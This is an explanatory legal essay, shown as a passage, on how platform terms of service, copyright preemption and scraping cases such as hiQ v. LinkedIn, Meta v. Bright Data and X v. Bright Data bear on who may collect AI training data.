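# Platform terms of service and who may collect AI training data

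## How a platform's terms decide who may train on its content

Developers train an AI model by running a learning program over a very large collection of text, images, sound or video, called the training corpus. Ordinary people posted much of this material on forums, social networks and video sites. The company behind each site sets a standard contract for all its users, called the terms of service or user agreement. Nobody negotiates these contracts and few people read them, but they cover who may copy the posts in bulk and train a model on them, and that permission is now worth a great deal of money.

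Copyright law also governs who may train on a platform's content, and copyright lawsuits get most of the attention. But a platform's terms can prohibit copying a post when copyright law allows it, or the reverse, so it helps to examine the terms before turning to the court cases.

### The clauses that matter

Reddit, the American discussion site, filed with California's attorney general the full User Agreement that took effect on 16 September 2024. Users keep whatever ownership they had in their words, but they grant Reddit a user licence, which is permission to use what they post. The licence is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable", and Reddit gives training AI models as an example of a permitted use. That example was still there in May 2026, when Dr_Jeff (2026) recorded it in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making,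 profiling or AI training* for a site that annotates terms of service.

The licence is royalty-free, so Reddit owes the author no payment. It is also irrevocable, so she cannot withdraw it, and it continues after her account closes. Because it is sublicensable, Reddit can pass the permission on to other companies. Because it is non-exclusive, the author can license the same post to anyone else, and Reddit has permission to use the post but no copyright in it.

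Reddit's agreement bars people from collecting data from the site by any means, automated or not, unless the terms or a separate agreement allow it. Automated crawlers are allowed if they follow robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages they may visit, but scraping, which means copying web content in bulk with automated software, still requires Reddit's prior written consent. The clause does not explain how crawling differs from scraping, so Reddit can allow a search engine and refuse a company that trains models. Another clause forbids using the site's content to build a competing product. X, formerly Twitter, has a scraping ban at least as broad. The law firm Skadden, in a memo to clients, quotes it as covering scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent.

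Software can also request data through an API, a channel the platform provides on terms it sets. Reddit has had one since 2008 and for years let developers do almost anything with it. In 2023 it announced new terms. According to a press report that techyes reproduces, access would stay free for moderation tools, education and research, while commercial uses such as training language models would need a separate agreement at an undisclosed price.

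That separate agreement is a data licence, a paid contract under which a platform lets an AI developer use its content. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its licence, according to a Reuters report that 404 Media cited, and Fortune (2025) lists OpenAI among the other buyers. Reddit held about a billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, according to company figures in BNN Bloomberg (2024), so Google's fee is roughly a third of a cent per item per year.

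Reddit's user licence and its scraping ban depend on each other. The licence gives Reddit something to sell, and the ban gives buyers a reason to pay for what they could otherwise copy from the open web. Anyone can read most of Reddit without an account, as the company itself points out.

### One post in four hands

Suppose a plumber named Ana writes a 400-word post about finding a leak behind a tiled wall. She publishes it on Tradetalk, an invented forum with the same terms as Reddit, where anyone can read it. She owns the copyright because she wrote every word.

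Tradetalk itself can train on the post the same afternoon. The user licence gives it copyright permission, and the scraping ban does not apply to a company reading its own database. But Ana can license only the rights she holds. If she had pasted in three pages of a published plumbing manual, Tradetalk would have no licence from the publisher. Reddit's agreement addresses this risk by having users warrant that they hold the necessary rights and promise to cover Reddit's losses if a third party makes a claim over their posts. A plumber probably could not cover the losses from a publisher's lawsuit, so even the platform faces copyright risk.

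A paying licensee needs a sublicence of Ana's permission, Tradetalk's written consent to collect the post, and usually a working feed. The data licence can supply all of this, except, again, permission for other people's work that users posted. It can also impose conditions. Reddit told Fortune that its agreements let it enforce users' right to delete their content, along with protections for privacy and against spam. So if Ana deletes her post, the licensee may have to remove it too, even though the permission she gave Tradetalk was irrevocable. Any control she still has comes from a contract between the two companies, to which she is not a party.

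An unlicensed scraper that copies the post from the public page infringes Ana's copyright unless she gives permission or the copying is fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It also breaches its contract with Tradetalk, unless it never agreed to the terms or a court refuses to enforce them. Reddit's agreement, for example, treats merely accessing the site as acceptance. But according to Skadden, courts generally do not enforce terms that sit behind an inconspicuous link unless the visitor actually knew of them. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, argues that when a bot copies the terms page, its operator gains actual knowledge of the terms.

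The last of the four is an open developer, a group that publishes its models, and often its training data, for others to use. It is in the same position as the scraper but has more to justify, because it gives Ana's 400 words to everyone who downloads the corpus. A court might accept copying for training and still object to republishing the full text. Reddit's agreement separately forbids distributing its content without written consent. Tradetalk would have little reason to sell the developer a licence to give the posts away, since that would undercut every later sale. Publication also makes the developer easy to catch, because Tradetalk can search a public corpus for its own pages but cannot search a private one. Atkinson proposes sparing nonprofits with a mainly scientific purpose from strict enforcement, but Tradetalk's terms contain no such exception.

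Because Ana's licence to Tradetalk is non-exclusive, the open developer could in principle ask her directly for her post, and she could email her own copy. This works well for one post but not for 16 billion comments by authors who mostly use pseudonyms.

### Why a copyright ruling leaves the contract standing

A copyright owner who sues for infringement must show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. She needs no prior dealings with the defendant, because copyright binds everyone. Fair use is a defence, and if it succeeds, the copying was lawful under copyright law.

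A platform that sues for breach of contract has to show an agreement, a broken promise and, ordinarily, some resulting loss. Only people who made the agreement can break it. Fair use is not a defense, just as it would not excuse an employee who broke a promise to keep a document confidential. Contract can also restrict copying that copyright allows, since people can promise not to copy facts or old texts that no one owns.

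The two claims also belong to different people. A non-exclusive licence does not let X stop others from reproducing its users' posts, as Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* explains, so the infringement claim over Ana's post is Ana's. She is unlikely to hire a lawyer over 400 words about tiles. Tradetalk has the money and the motive, and what it has to sue on is mainly its contract. (Platforms can also attack the way a scraper got in. Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025) describes a Reddit complaint about false identities and proxies, where most suits against AI developers are about infringement and fair use.)

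The table shows where each of the four stands under the two possible answers to the fair use question, assuming the terms are binding and courts will enforce them.

| Who trains on Ana's post | If training is fair use | If training is infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Tradetalk | Trains, and hardly needs the user licence | Trains under the user licence |
| Paying licensee | Still needs Tradetalk's consent to collect the post | Trains under a sublicence |
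| Unlicensed scraper | Faces Tradetalk's contract claim | Faces Ana's copyright claim and Tradetalk's contract claim |
| Open developer | Faces Tradetalk's contract claim, and perhaps Ana's claim over the republished text | Faces both claims, over training and over republication |

According to *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), which describes an effort to assemble training data free of copyright trouble, contract claims "may very well remain as independent legal risks" even if courts find some training to be fair use.

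### Where the US copyright rulings stand

American courts had not settled the fair use question by early November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Two federal judges in California ruled on it in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found fair use for the AI company, though one said such copying will often be illegal. Each decision depended on the evidence in its own case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In *Bartz*, the judge treated the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library, and Anthropic later settled the claims over those books for $1.5 billion. How a developer obtained its copies can therefore matter as much as how it used them, even under copyright law.

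The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, went the other way. On 29 September 2026 it held that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search engine on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that the headnotes were original enough to protect and that ROSS had used them to compete with their owner. The court considered the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). It is uncertain how widely the ruling will apply. ROSS's product found existing court opinions and did not generate text, a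 point the judges emphasized, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Thomson Reuters also owned the material ROSS copied, whereas a forum does not own its users' posts.

Dozens of suits remain, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The most closely watched, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, combines a dozen cases that authors, news publishers and others brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and he has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Written argument was complete by 24 November, when the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

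### Copyright preemption

The table is based on the assumption that courts will enforce the scraping ban. In the United States, even a scraper that plainly agreed to the terms can argue that copyright preemption bars the platform's contract claim. Under this rule, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that duplicate or obstruct it, and contract law is state law. Courts use two tests for preemption.

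Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, as published on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, no one may claim under state law a right "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights within the general scope of copyright". Those exclusive rights include copying, adapting and distributing a work. According to *1844. Copyright Law*, an entry in the Justice Department's legal manual, section 301 bars a state-law claim when the material falls within the subject matter of copyright and the state-law right is equivalent to a right that copyright grants.

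Ana's post easily meets the subject-matter part. A two-word reply to it would too, even though no one could copyright two words, because the congressional report that the manual quotes extends the rule to writing too unoriginal for protection and to works in the public domain. Otherwise states could restrict material that Congress had left free to use.

Equivalence is harder to judge, because courts look for an extra element beyond copying that makes the state claim different in kind from an infringement claim. A platform will argue that the promise is the extra element, since a contract binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright also binds strangers. The Seventh Circuit accepted roughly this reasoning in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). A scraper will reply that a promise not to copy is effectively a copyright when everyone who opens a web page has to make it. In *ML Genius v. Google*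 (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law can displace some contract claims of this sort. The outcome may therefore depend on where the platform sues and how its lawyers drafted the clause. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a promise to pay for data is safer than a bare promise not to copy, and avoids preemption under section 301 almost everywhere except perhaps in the Second Circuit.

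Under the other test, conflict preemption, state law gives way where it would defeat the purposes of a federal statute. An extra element does not save a claim under this test. The court asks how enforcement would affect the balance Congress struck between an author's power to decide who may use her work and the limits on copyright, including fair use and the free availability of unprotected material. A scraping ban can interfere with all three. A contract that protects some interest outside copyright, such as users' privacy, has a better chance of surviving. A federal court in California used this test in 2024 to dismiss X's contract claim against the scraping company Bright Data, though one trial court's reasoning does not bind other courts.

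Conflict preemption also complicates the table, because it connects the two bodies of law that the table separates. If courts decide that training is fair use, Tradetalk's ban would forbid something that federal law permits, which would strengthen the scraper's argument for preemption. A broad win for AI developers on fair use could therefore weaken scraping bans even if no court had ruled on one.

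AI developers have reason to be ambivalent about preemption, because if it defeats Tradetalk's clause, it may also defeat similar clauses in their own terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that many developers claim fair use for what they scraped while their terms bar competitors from learning from their models.

### The claim under examination

Terms of service may do more than copyright rulings to determine who can lawfully build a large training corpus. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, comes close to this claim by arguing that valid contractual restrictions can block a developer's access to data and so make its copyright defence moot. It relies partly on *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, a 2015 European ruling that let a website enforce its terms over a database without copyright protection. The argument depends largely on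 the restrictions being valid, which scrapers in the United States dispute by denying that they agreed to the terms and by arguing that federal copyright law preempts them.

Several findings would count against the claim. If courts usually hold that scrapers never agreed to the terms, or that copyright law overrides the platform's contract, then the terms decide little and only Ana's rights remain. The claim would also be weaker if copyright owners' suits forced platforms and their paying licensees to stop training, even though their contracts allow it. A statute can also override the terms, as the European Union's 2019 copyright directive does for text and data mining by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and the more developers such a rule covers, the less the terms decide. The terms also decide little in practice if large corpora keep the same content after websites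 rewrite their terms and the corpora's builders face no legal consequences.

Rules based on consent seem to favour platforms over open developers. In the example of Ana's post, Tradetalk obtained her consent in a signup form, while the open developer would have to find her. But the advantage depends on how easily a platform can get that consent. If the law made Tradetalk go back to its users for separate consent to AI training, and most of them ignored the request, Tradetalk would lose much of its lead.

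## When a website's terms bind a scraper: hiQ v. LinkedIn and Meta v. Bright Data

A platform can enforce its scraping ban only against someone who agreed to it. Whether a visitor has agreed depends largely on the site's design.

In a clickwrap agreement, the visitor must tick a box or press a button marked "I agree" before going further. The click is good evidence of consent even if she didn't read the terms. In a browsewrap agreement, the site posts its terms behind a link and declares that anyone who keeps browsing has accepted them. Courts often decline to enforce browsewrap terms if the link is easy to miss.

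A platform's terms usually bind a scraper that has an account. Facebook's sign-up screen has a link to the terms and a notice that creating an account means agreeing to them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) that users can sign up without pressing an "accept" button or opening the link. Bright Data, the scraping company, still conceded that the terms bound it for as long as it had accounts.

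A crawler that never logs in can get a page without passing through a sign-up screen. If a developer's crawler copies Ana's post from Tradetalk this way, Tradetalk has to argue that the developer accepted its terms by visiting the site. If the developer also has a Tradetalk account, perhaps for advertising, Tradetalk can point to the sign-up as acceptance, and the dispute becomes whether the terms cover what the crawler did while logged out. Judge Edward Chen, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, heard two cases about scrapers that had accounts and copied public pages. He ruled that the platform's scraping ban covered the copying in one case but not in the other.

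### hiQ and the computer intrusion law

hiQ Labs was a small data analytics company. Its bots copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles, and it sold employers two products based on them. Keeper predicted which employees other firms were likely to recruit away, and Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a workforce. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop. The letter cited, among other laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal computer intrusion law, which makes it a crime to take information from a computer "without authorization" and lets some victims sue. hiQ went to court first, and Judge Chen ordered LinkedIn to leave the public profiles open to it while the case ran. LinkedIn appealed.

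The appeal depended on whether LinkedIn's letter had made it unlawful for hiQ to read pages that everyone else could read. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, Judge Berzon (2022) concluded in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* that it probably had not. She reasoned that the word "authorization" suggests a place that people need permission to enter. If anyone may enter and the owner turns one person away, people would ordinarily call that a ban, not a lack of authorization. The history of the act supported her reading. Congress compared the offence to breaking and entering, and the 1984 version covered only certain computers that were closed to the public, such as those holding national security or financial data.

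Berzon then sorted computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had said that liability under the CFAA depends on whether a gate is up or down, and Berzon reasoned that a public web page has no gate. She distinguished an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable, because that company had collected Facebook data from behind a password. She also thought courts should read the CFAA narrowly because it is mainly a criminal statute.

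This ruling was on a temporary order, so hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" about the law. The case ended before any court made a final ruling on scraping public profiles.

The temporary order also required the judges to consider the public interest. They warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide freely who may collect data that the companies display publicly and use themselves, but do not own, "risks the possible creation of information monopolies that would disserve the public interest". Scrapers have quoted this warning ever since. LinkedIn was developing a rival to Skill Mapper at the time. About a month before the letter, a LinkedIn marketing director learned that hiQ's product ran on scraped profiles and emailed colleagues that "knocking out the competition" would make her work easier, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's later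 order, *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). LinkedIn had meanwhile expressly permitted Google's search engine to crawl the site.

LinkedIn replied that the order would invite attacks on its servers and force sites to put their public pages behind passwords. The judges took the risk of attacks seriously but noted that the order still allowed LinkedIn to block attackers.

The passage on information monopolies applies well to AI training data, because a platform that sells data licences also decides who can collect posts it does not own. But the judges were considering whether a temporary order served the public interest, and they did not hold that a scraping ban is void. Berzon listed other claims a website might still bring against a scraper, including copyright infringement, trespass and breach of contract.

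### How hiQ lost on contract

LinkedIn pursued the contract claim, and Judge Chen ruled on it in November 2022. hiQ did not dispute that it had a contract with LinkedIn. It had accepted the User Agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions, and kept a company page on the site. In 2015 someone had emailed hiQ's chief executive the clause against scraping.

hiQ disputed the meaning of the agreement, which told members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Chen answered that a warning to members does not give third parties permission to scrape. hiQ also pointed out that LinkedIn scraped its own competitors, but Chen thought this irrelevant to the meaning of plain words. Finally, hiQ argued that the ban on copying was absurdly broad because every browser copies the page it displays. Chen disagreed, writing that no reasonable user would read the agreement as forbidding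 people to visit the site. He found that hiQ had breached the agreement by scraping, although most of what it scraped was visible without an account.

Chen did not, however, hold hiQ liable for the scraping. LinkedIn may have known about it as early as 2014, and its employees had attended hiQ's conferences, spoken at them and accepted awards there. A jury could conclude that LinkedIn had given up its right to object, or had led hiQ to rely on its silence, so Chen left those defences for trial. He granted judgment only on the smaller matter of fake accounts. hiQ had hired contractors to check profiles while logged in, and when LinkedIn restricted their accounts, hiQ told them to make fake ones. *hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, reported that LinkedIn had won its motion on the contract claim, which is more than the order granted.

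The case never went to trial. hiQ had wound down its business in 2018, and the remaining dispute was over liability. The companies filed a settlement on 6 December 2022, and the court entered the agreed judgment two days later, according to Neuburger's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022). Under LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ owed $500,000 and had to delete its scraping software and LinkedIn data. It also had to stop scraping the site without permission, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not".

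hiQ even conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, on the basis of its data collection and its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. That looks like a reversal of the Ninth Circuit ruling but is not one. The concession was part of a bargain between the parties and sets no precedent, as ZwillGen, a law firm, explained in *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022).

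A scraper can defeat a CFAA claim and still be liable for breach of contract, because the CFAA claim depends on whether the page was closed to the public, while the contract claim depends on what the scraper agreed to. In the Ninth Circuit, breaking a website's terms is not by itself a CFAA violation. A scraper that agreed not to copy a page is still bound by that promise even if the page is public.

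This matters for AI developers because a large one probably has accounts on most big platforms. Chen attributed the fake accounts to hiQ because it had closely directed how its contractors logged in, and a developer that pays people to check training data on a platform could face the same argument. The case did not test whether the agreement binds a developer without an account. LinkedIn wrote its agreement to cover anyone who accesses the site, but hiQ had signed up.

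### Why Meta's terms did not reach logged-out scraping

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraped data and the tools to collect it. One product was a set of 615 million Instagram records priced at $860,000. The company had Facebook and Instagram accounts for advertising. In late 2022 it closed them and told Meta that it rejected the terms. Meta sued for breach of contract in January 2023, and Judge Chen ruled for Bright Data on 23 January 2024.

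Meta first tried and failed to show that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. It did show that Bright Data's tools defeated CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Judge Chen considered defeating a CAPTCHA, which slows bots down, different from getting past a password, which limits entry to particular people.

That left the wording. Facebook's terms forbade users to "access or collect data from our Products using automated means" without permission, and Instagram had a similar clause. Read alone, the Facebook clause covers any bot. But the terms as a whole governed "your use of Facebook", and Chen concluded that "use" meant what account holders do while logged in. He pointed out that:

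- the rules on who could use Facebook concerned accounts and passwords;
- the terms described a personalised service paid for by advertising, which depended on people logging in;
- Facebook's own help pages told people that they had to create an account in order to use Facebook;
- the 2009 terms had applied to visitors "whether or not you are a registered member of Facebook", and Meta had since removed that clause.

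Meta had some good arguments that people could "use" its sites without logging in. Anyone who loads a Facebook page uses Meta's servers, and Instagram's terms applied to people who "create an Instagram account or use Instagram", which suggests that a person can use Instagram without creating an account. Chen accepted that both readings were reasonable. But when a contract remains ambiguous, California courts prefer the reading less favorable to whoever wrote it, especially if the other side had no chance to negotiate.

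Meta also relied on a clause that kept parts of the Facebook terms, including the scraping ban, in force after an account closed. Under Meta's reading, someone who opened an account and deleted it minutes later could never again scrape a public Facebook page, while someone who had never joined could. Chen found this absurd. As another reason to read the clause narrowly, he quoted the Ninth Circuit's passage on information monopolies, replacing LinkedIn's name with Meta's. Meta could still sue over data that someone scraped in breach of the terms before closing an account, even if they sold it later.

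*Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the ruling a bombshell, but much of it depends on how Meta worded its terms. LinkedIn's ban had covered hiQ's scraping of public profiles, and a platform with similar terms could probably bring the same contract claim against an account holder. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that had represented hiQ, wrote that the ruling left many questions open for scrapers and websites. The ruling also did not involve copyright preemption, the issue that later decided X's claims against Bright Data.

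Chen also wrote that visitors without accounts do not see Meta's terms and so "cannot be bound thereby". This part of the reasoning would be harder for a platform to get around by rewriting its terms.

### Terms for visitors and login walls

A platform that wants to stop logged-out scraping can try to extend its contract to visitors, or it can close its pages to them. Both approaches predate 2024. Facebook had a clause covering visitors by 2009, which it later abandoned, and LinkedIn was already trying to bind visitors through its agreement during the hiQ dispute. Reddit's agreement of September 2024, eight months after the Meta ruling, also treats accessing the site as accepting the terms.

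Such a clause removes the doubt about what "use" means, but the platform still has to show that the visitor agreed. A warning letter can prove that a scraper knew the terms, and Atkinson argues that the scraper's own copy of the terms page can too. But knowing the terms may not amount to agreeing to them. Meta had emailed its terms to Bright Data, which wrote back refusing them and kept scraping. Chen held that the terms did not cover the scraping, so he did not have to decide whether a company can accept a contract by conduct while refusing it in writing. A platform whose terms include a clause for visitors would have to address that question.

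A login wall, which hides pages from anyone who has not signed in, avoids most of this difficulty because a scraper has to create an account and agree to the terms to get through. The CFAA also protects this kind of barrier, so a scraper that gets around it risks an intrusion claim. Facebook and Instagram had a partial wall when Meta sued, and visitors could see a limited amount before the sites sent them to a login screen. The wall did not help Meta in court because Bright Data collected only what was outside it.

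A login wall also keeps out ordinary readers. Berzon had noted that LinkedIn could stop free riders by removing public profiles, but that this would harm many members and possibly reduce its own revenue. People put their work history on LinkedIn partly so that strangers will find it. A forum that hides Ana's post behind a login loses readers who search for advice about a leak behind a tiled wall.

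Platforms also use technical measures to block bots, whether or not the law allows scraping. LinkedIn blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, according to evidence in the hiQ appeal. In the spring of 2017, before receiving LinkedIn's letter, hiQ found that LinkedIn was already blocking at least 99 per cent of its requests.

### LinkedIn's suits of 2025 and 2026

LinkedIn has since focused on scrapers that it accuses of using fake accounts. It sued Proxycurl, a business data service, alleging that the company had created hundreds of thousands of fake accounts and scraped millions of profiles, according to Marketing-Interactive. Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data* (2025) reports that LinkedIn was instrumental in shutting down a scraping company that year. The company appears to be Proxycurl.

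On 2 October 2025, LinkedIn sued another company, ProAPIs, for violating its terms and several laws (Atkins, 2025, *LinkedIn Sues Over Alleged 'Industrial-Scale' Data Scraping*). LinkedIn alleged that ProAPIs ran millions of fake accounts and charged customers up to $15,000 a month for scraped data, The Record reported in *LinkedIn sues software company allegedly scraping data from millions of profiles*. According to the complaint, some of that data was available only behind LinkedIn's "password wall". In February 2026, the companies told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle and would submit an agreed judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026). They did not disclose the settlement's terms.

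These cases were easier for LinkedIn than one against a crawler that never signs up. Creating an account means accepting the User Agreement, and creating a false one breaches it, so LinkedIn does not need to prove that someone who only visited the site agreed to its terms. Catching fake accounts in time is harder. AI tools help bots pass for people, and a site may recognise a fake account only from its pattern of use. By then the site may have "already lost tons of data", as an interviewee named Mahari told Bloomberg Government for *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter*.

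## X v. Bright Data: can a platform forbid copying of posts it does not own?

Meta lost to Bright Data mainly because its terms did not clearly cover people who scraped without logging in. X's terms, by contrast, applied to anyone who registered for an account or simply viewed the site, and they banned all scraping without X's written consent. X sued Bright Data in July 2023, and its case raised the question of whether a platform can use its terms to stop other companies from copying posts that belong to its users. Judge Chen had not needed to decide that question in Meta's case.

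The case went to Judge William Alsup of the same federal trial court. At a hearing in January 2024 he told X "you don't own the internet", according to Law360's timeline, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. He dismissed the complaint that May, let X revive part of it in November, and in April 2025 allowed Bright Data to pursue antitrust claims against X.

### X's contract with Bright Data

Under X's terms, users owned their posts and gave X a non-exclusive licence to copy, adapt and distribute them and to let others do the same. Besides the scraping ban, the terms forbade anyone to reproduce or sell content from the site except through channels that X provided, such as its API, for which developers paid a subscription.

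Bright Data sold scraped data, scraping tools and access to proxy servers, which relay requests so that they reach a website from a different internet address. X did not at first allege that anyone had logged in to scrape. Bright Data had opened an X account by 2016, but it said it had since closed the account and had not accepted X's terms merely by continuing to scrape.

Alsup rejected that argument in *Order Dismissing Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Bright Data knew that X banned scraping and kept scraping anyway, so in Alsup's view it had agreed to X's terms by its conduct. Less than four months earlier, Chen had written that Meta's terms could not bind visitors without accounts, who do not see them. Alsup's approach is worse for AI developers, since a large one could hardly deny knowing that X bans scraping.

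### Three conflicts with copyright law

Although Alsup accepted that X had a contract with Bright Data, he dismissed the whole complaint. The claims about the use of X's servers failed because X had not described any real damage. When he asked X's lawyer whether the company could tell if Bright Data was intruding, the lawyer answered, "we can't". The claims about copying and selling posts failed under conflict preemption because Alsup found that they conflicted with the Copyright Act in three ways.

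X's claims interfered with the rights of its own users, whose non-exclusive licence gave X no right to exclude others from using their posts. Alsup gave the example of people who post their own photographs on X. They had permitted X to show the photographs to the world and to let others do so, yet X claimed a right to stop others from copying them.

Alsup also objected that X's claims overrode fair use. X's terms banned copying whether or not it was fair use, so people who wanted to make fair use of posts on X would first have to get X's permission and pay for it. He did not decide whether Bright Data's copying was fair use.

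Finally, X was trying to control material that copyright law leaves free to everyone, such as likes, user names and very short comments.

Alsup wrote that copyright law should not block similar claims by a platform trying to protect its users' privacy. But X had complained that scraping interfered with its own data sales, and he concluded that X was happy to let others copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

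X could have tried to obtain a real right to exclude copiers by having users transfer their copyright or grant an exclusive licence. But American law shields platforms from most liability for what other people publish on them, and from some copyright claims over users' uploads, and Alsup explained that a platform that took ownership of the posts could jeopardise both protections. In his view, X wanted to keep the protections and also have an owner's power to charge for copying. Reddit's licence from its users is also non-exclusive, so it would face the same choice.

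### The argument that a contract binds only its parties

Platforms usually defend scraping bans with the reasoning of *ProCD*, a 1996 Seventh Circuit decision. The defendant had bought a database of telephone listings on disc and resold access to the listings online, although the licence limited him to non-commercial use. Copyright law did not protect the listings, but the court enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, so everyone else could still copy the listings.

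The law professor Rub writes in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* that the Ninth Circuit's cases tend to follow *ProCD* when a defendant argues that a contract right is equivalent to copyright. Alsup avoided those cases by looking at conflict with copyright law instead of equivalence. He also noted that the *ProCD* judges had declined to say that every contract is safe from preemption. But the argument about parties still applies, and it is stronger against some of his three conflicts than others.

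It works best against the conflict with authors' rights. Suppose Ana posts a photograph of her leaking pipe on X. X's ban does not stop her from emailing the photograph to Bright Data or licensing it to anyone. She loses only the ability to let people take it from her page on X. Rub also thinks this conflict might seem minor, since X's users do not normally grant scraping licences.

The fair use question is harder, although fair use is ordinarily no defence to a contract claim. Rub calls this part of the ruling the crux, and expects critics to say that Alsup came close to treating fair use as a right, when it is only a defence to an infringement claim. Alsup's approach could threaten almost every scraping ban if other courts adopted it. The ruling's argument that the ban conflicts with copyright law over facts is open to a similar objection, because the defendant in *ProCD* also copied facts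 and lost.

Alsup answered that X's terms operated on a different scale from an ordinary contract. Two companies that negotiate a deal can adjust their own rights under copyright law without affecting anyone else's, but X had imposed its terms on hundreds of millions of people, none of whom could negotiate. Rub agrees that this matters, because standard terms at that scale work almost like a property right. He says the case for preemption would have been much weaker if X and Bright Data had negotiated their agreement.

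The order's contract and preemption rulings are in some tension. Alsup stressed that Bright Data was bound because it was a sophisticated company that knew the terms, but on preemption he treated the terms as something X had imposed on the public. Still, his contract finding weakens the argument that a contract binds only its parties. If opening a page on X with knowledge of the terms counts as agreement, then nearly everyone in a position to scrape the site is a party. The outsiders who remain free to copy are mostly people who have never heard of the ban or never visit X. In *ProCD*, by contrast, anyone could compile the same listings from telephone directories without touching the plaintiff's disc.

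Alsup had little precedent for the ruling. The Ninth Circuit had never decided whether conflict preemption applies to a scraping ban, so he borrowed much of his method from *In re Jackson* (2020), a Second Circuit case about a celebrity's right to control the use of his name and likeness. He also relied on the Ninth Circuit's warning in *hiQ* about information monopolies. Rub relays the lawyer Kieran McCarthy's objection that judges quote this warning but somewhat overlook that LinkedIn ultimately won *hiQ* by enforcing its User Agreement.

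Meta could respond to its defeat by rewriting its terms, but X could not fix this problem so easily. Rub notes that a platform cannot avoid a conflict with federal law by rewording its contract or choosing another state's law to govern it.

### X's second attempt on copying

X filed a new complaint with new lawyers. Alsup had removed its previous firm, Quinn Emanuel, in July 2024 because it had represented Bright Data in a closely related case. In November, Alsup ruled in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) that the new complaint fixed none of the problems with the claims about copying, and he did not let X amend them again.

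X had now disclaimed any exclusive copyright in users' posts and acknowledged that users could license them to anyone, including Bright Data. Alsup thought this made X's position worse, because it confirmed that the right to exclude copiers belonged to other people. (Asking those people would be impractical, since by X's own count users posted 500 million times a day.)

X then argued that copyright law could not conflict with its control over follower lists and similar data, because copyright does not protect them. Alsup replied that preemption covers more material than copyright protects. He compared X to a historian who collects facts and other people's quotations in a book. If a second historian copies only the facts and quotations, the first may feel cheated, but copyright law gives him no remedy for the labour of collecting them.

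X also raised privacy, which Alsup had said might save a claim. It argued that it could not honour users' requests to delete their data once a scraper had copied it, and that Bright Data seemed willing to sell to anyone. Alsup accepted these as reasons to bring a claim that protected privacy, but X's claim did not do so, and X sold much of the same material to its own subscribers. A platform would have a better chance if it sued to make a scraper delete its users' personal data and did not sell that data itself.

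### Trespass to X's servers

X did much better with its claims about access. The main one was trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. A person who leans on a parked car interferes with it, but the owner has a claim only if the car is damaged or she loses the use of it for a substantial time. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to computers in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a man had sent unwanted emails to Intel's employees. Intel lost because the emails had not impaired its computers, and the time its staff spent trying to block them did not count as damage to the machines.

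X therefore had to explain how scraping impaired its servers even though, by X's own figures, scrapers accounted for only 3 to 5 per cent of total traffic. X alleged that they sent requests in unusual patterns, making up 10 to 20 per cent of traffic at some moments and 99 per cent of requests at some locations on the site. It also alleged that they requested old or obscure material that it had to fetch from slower and more expensive storage.

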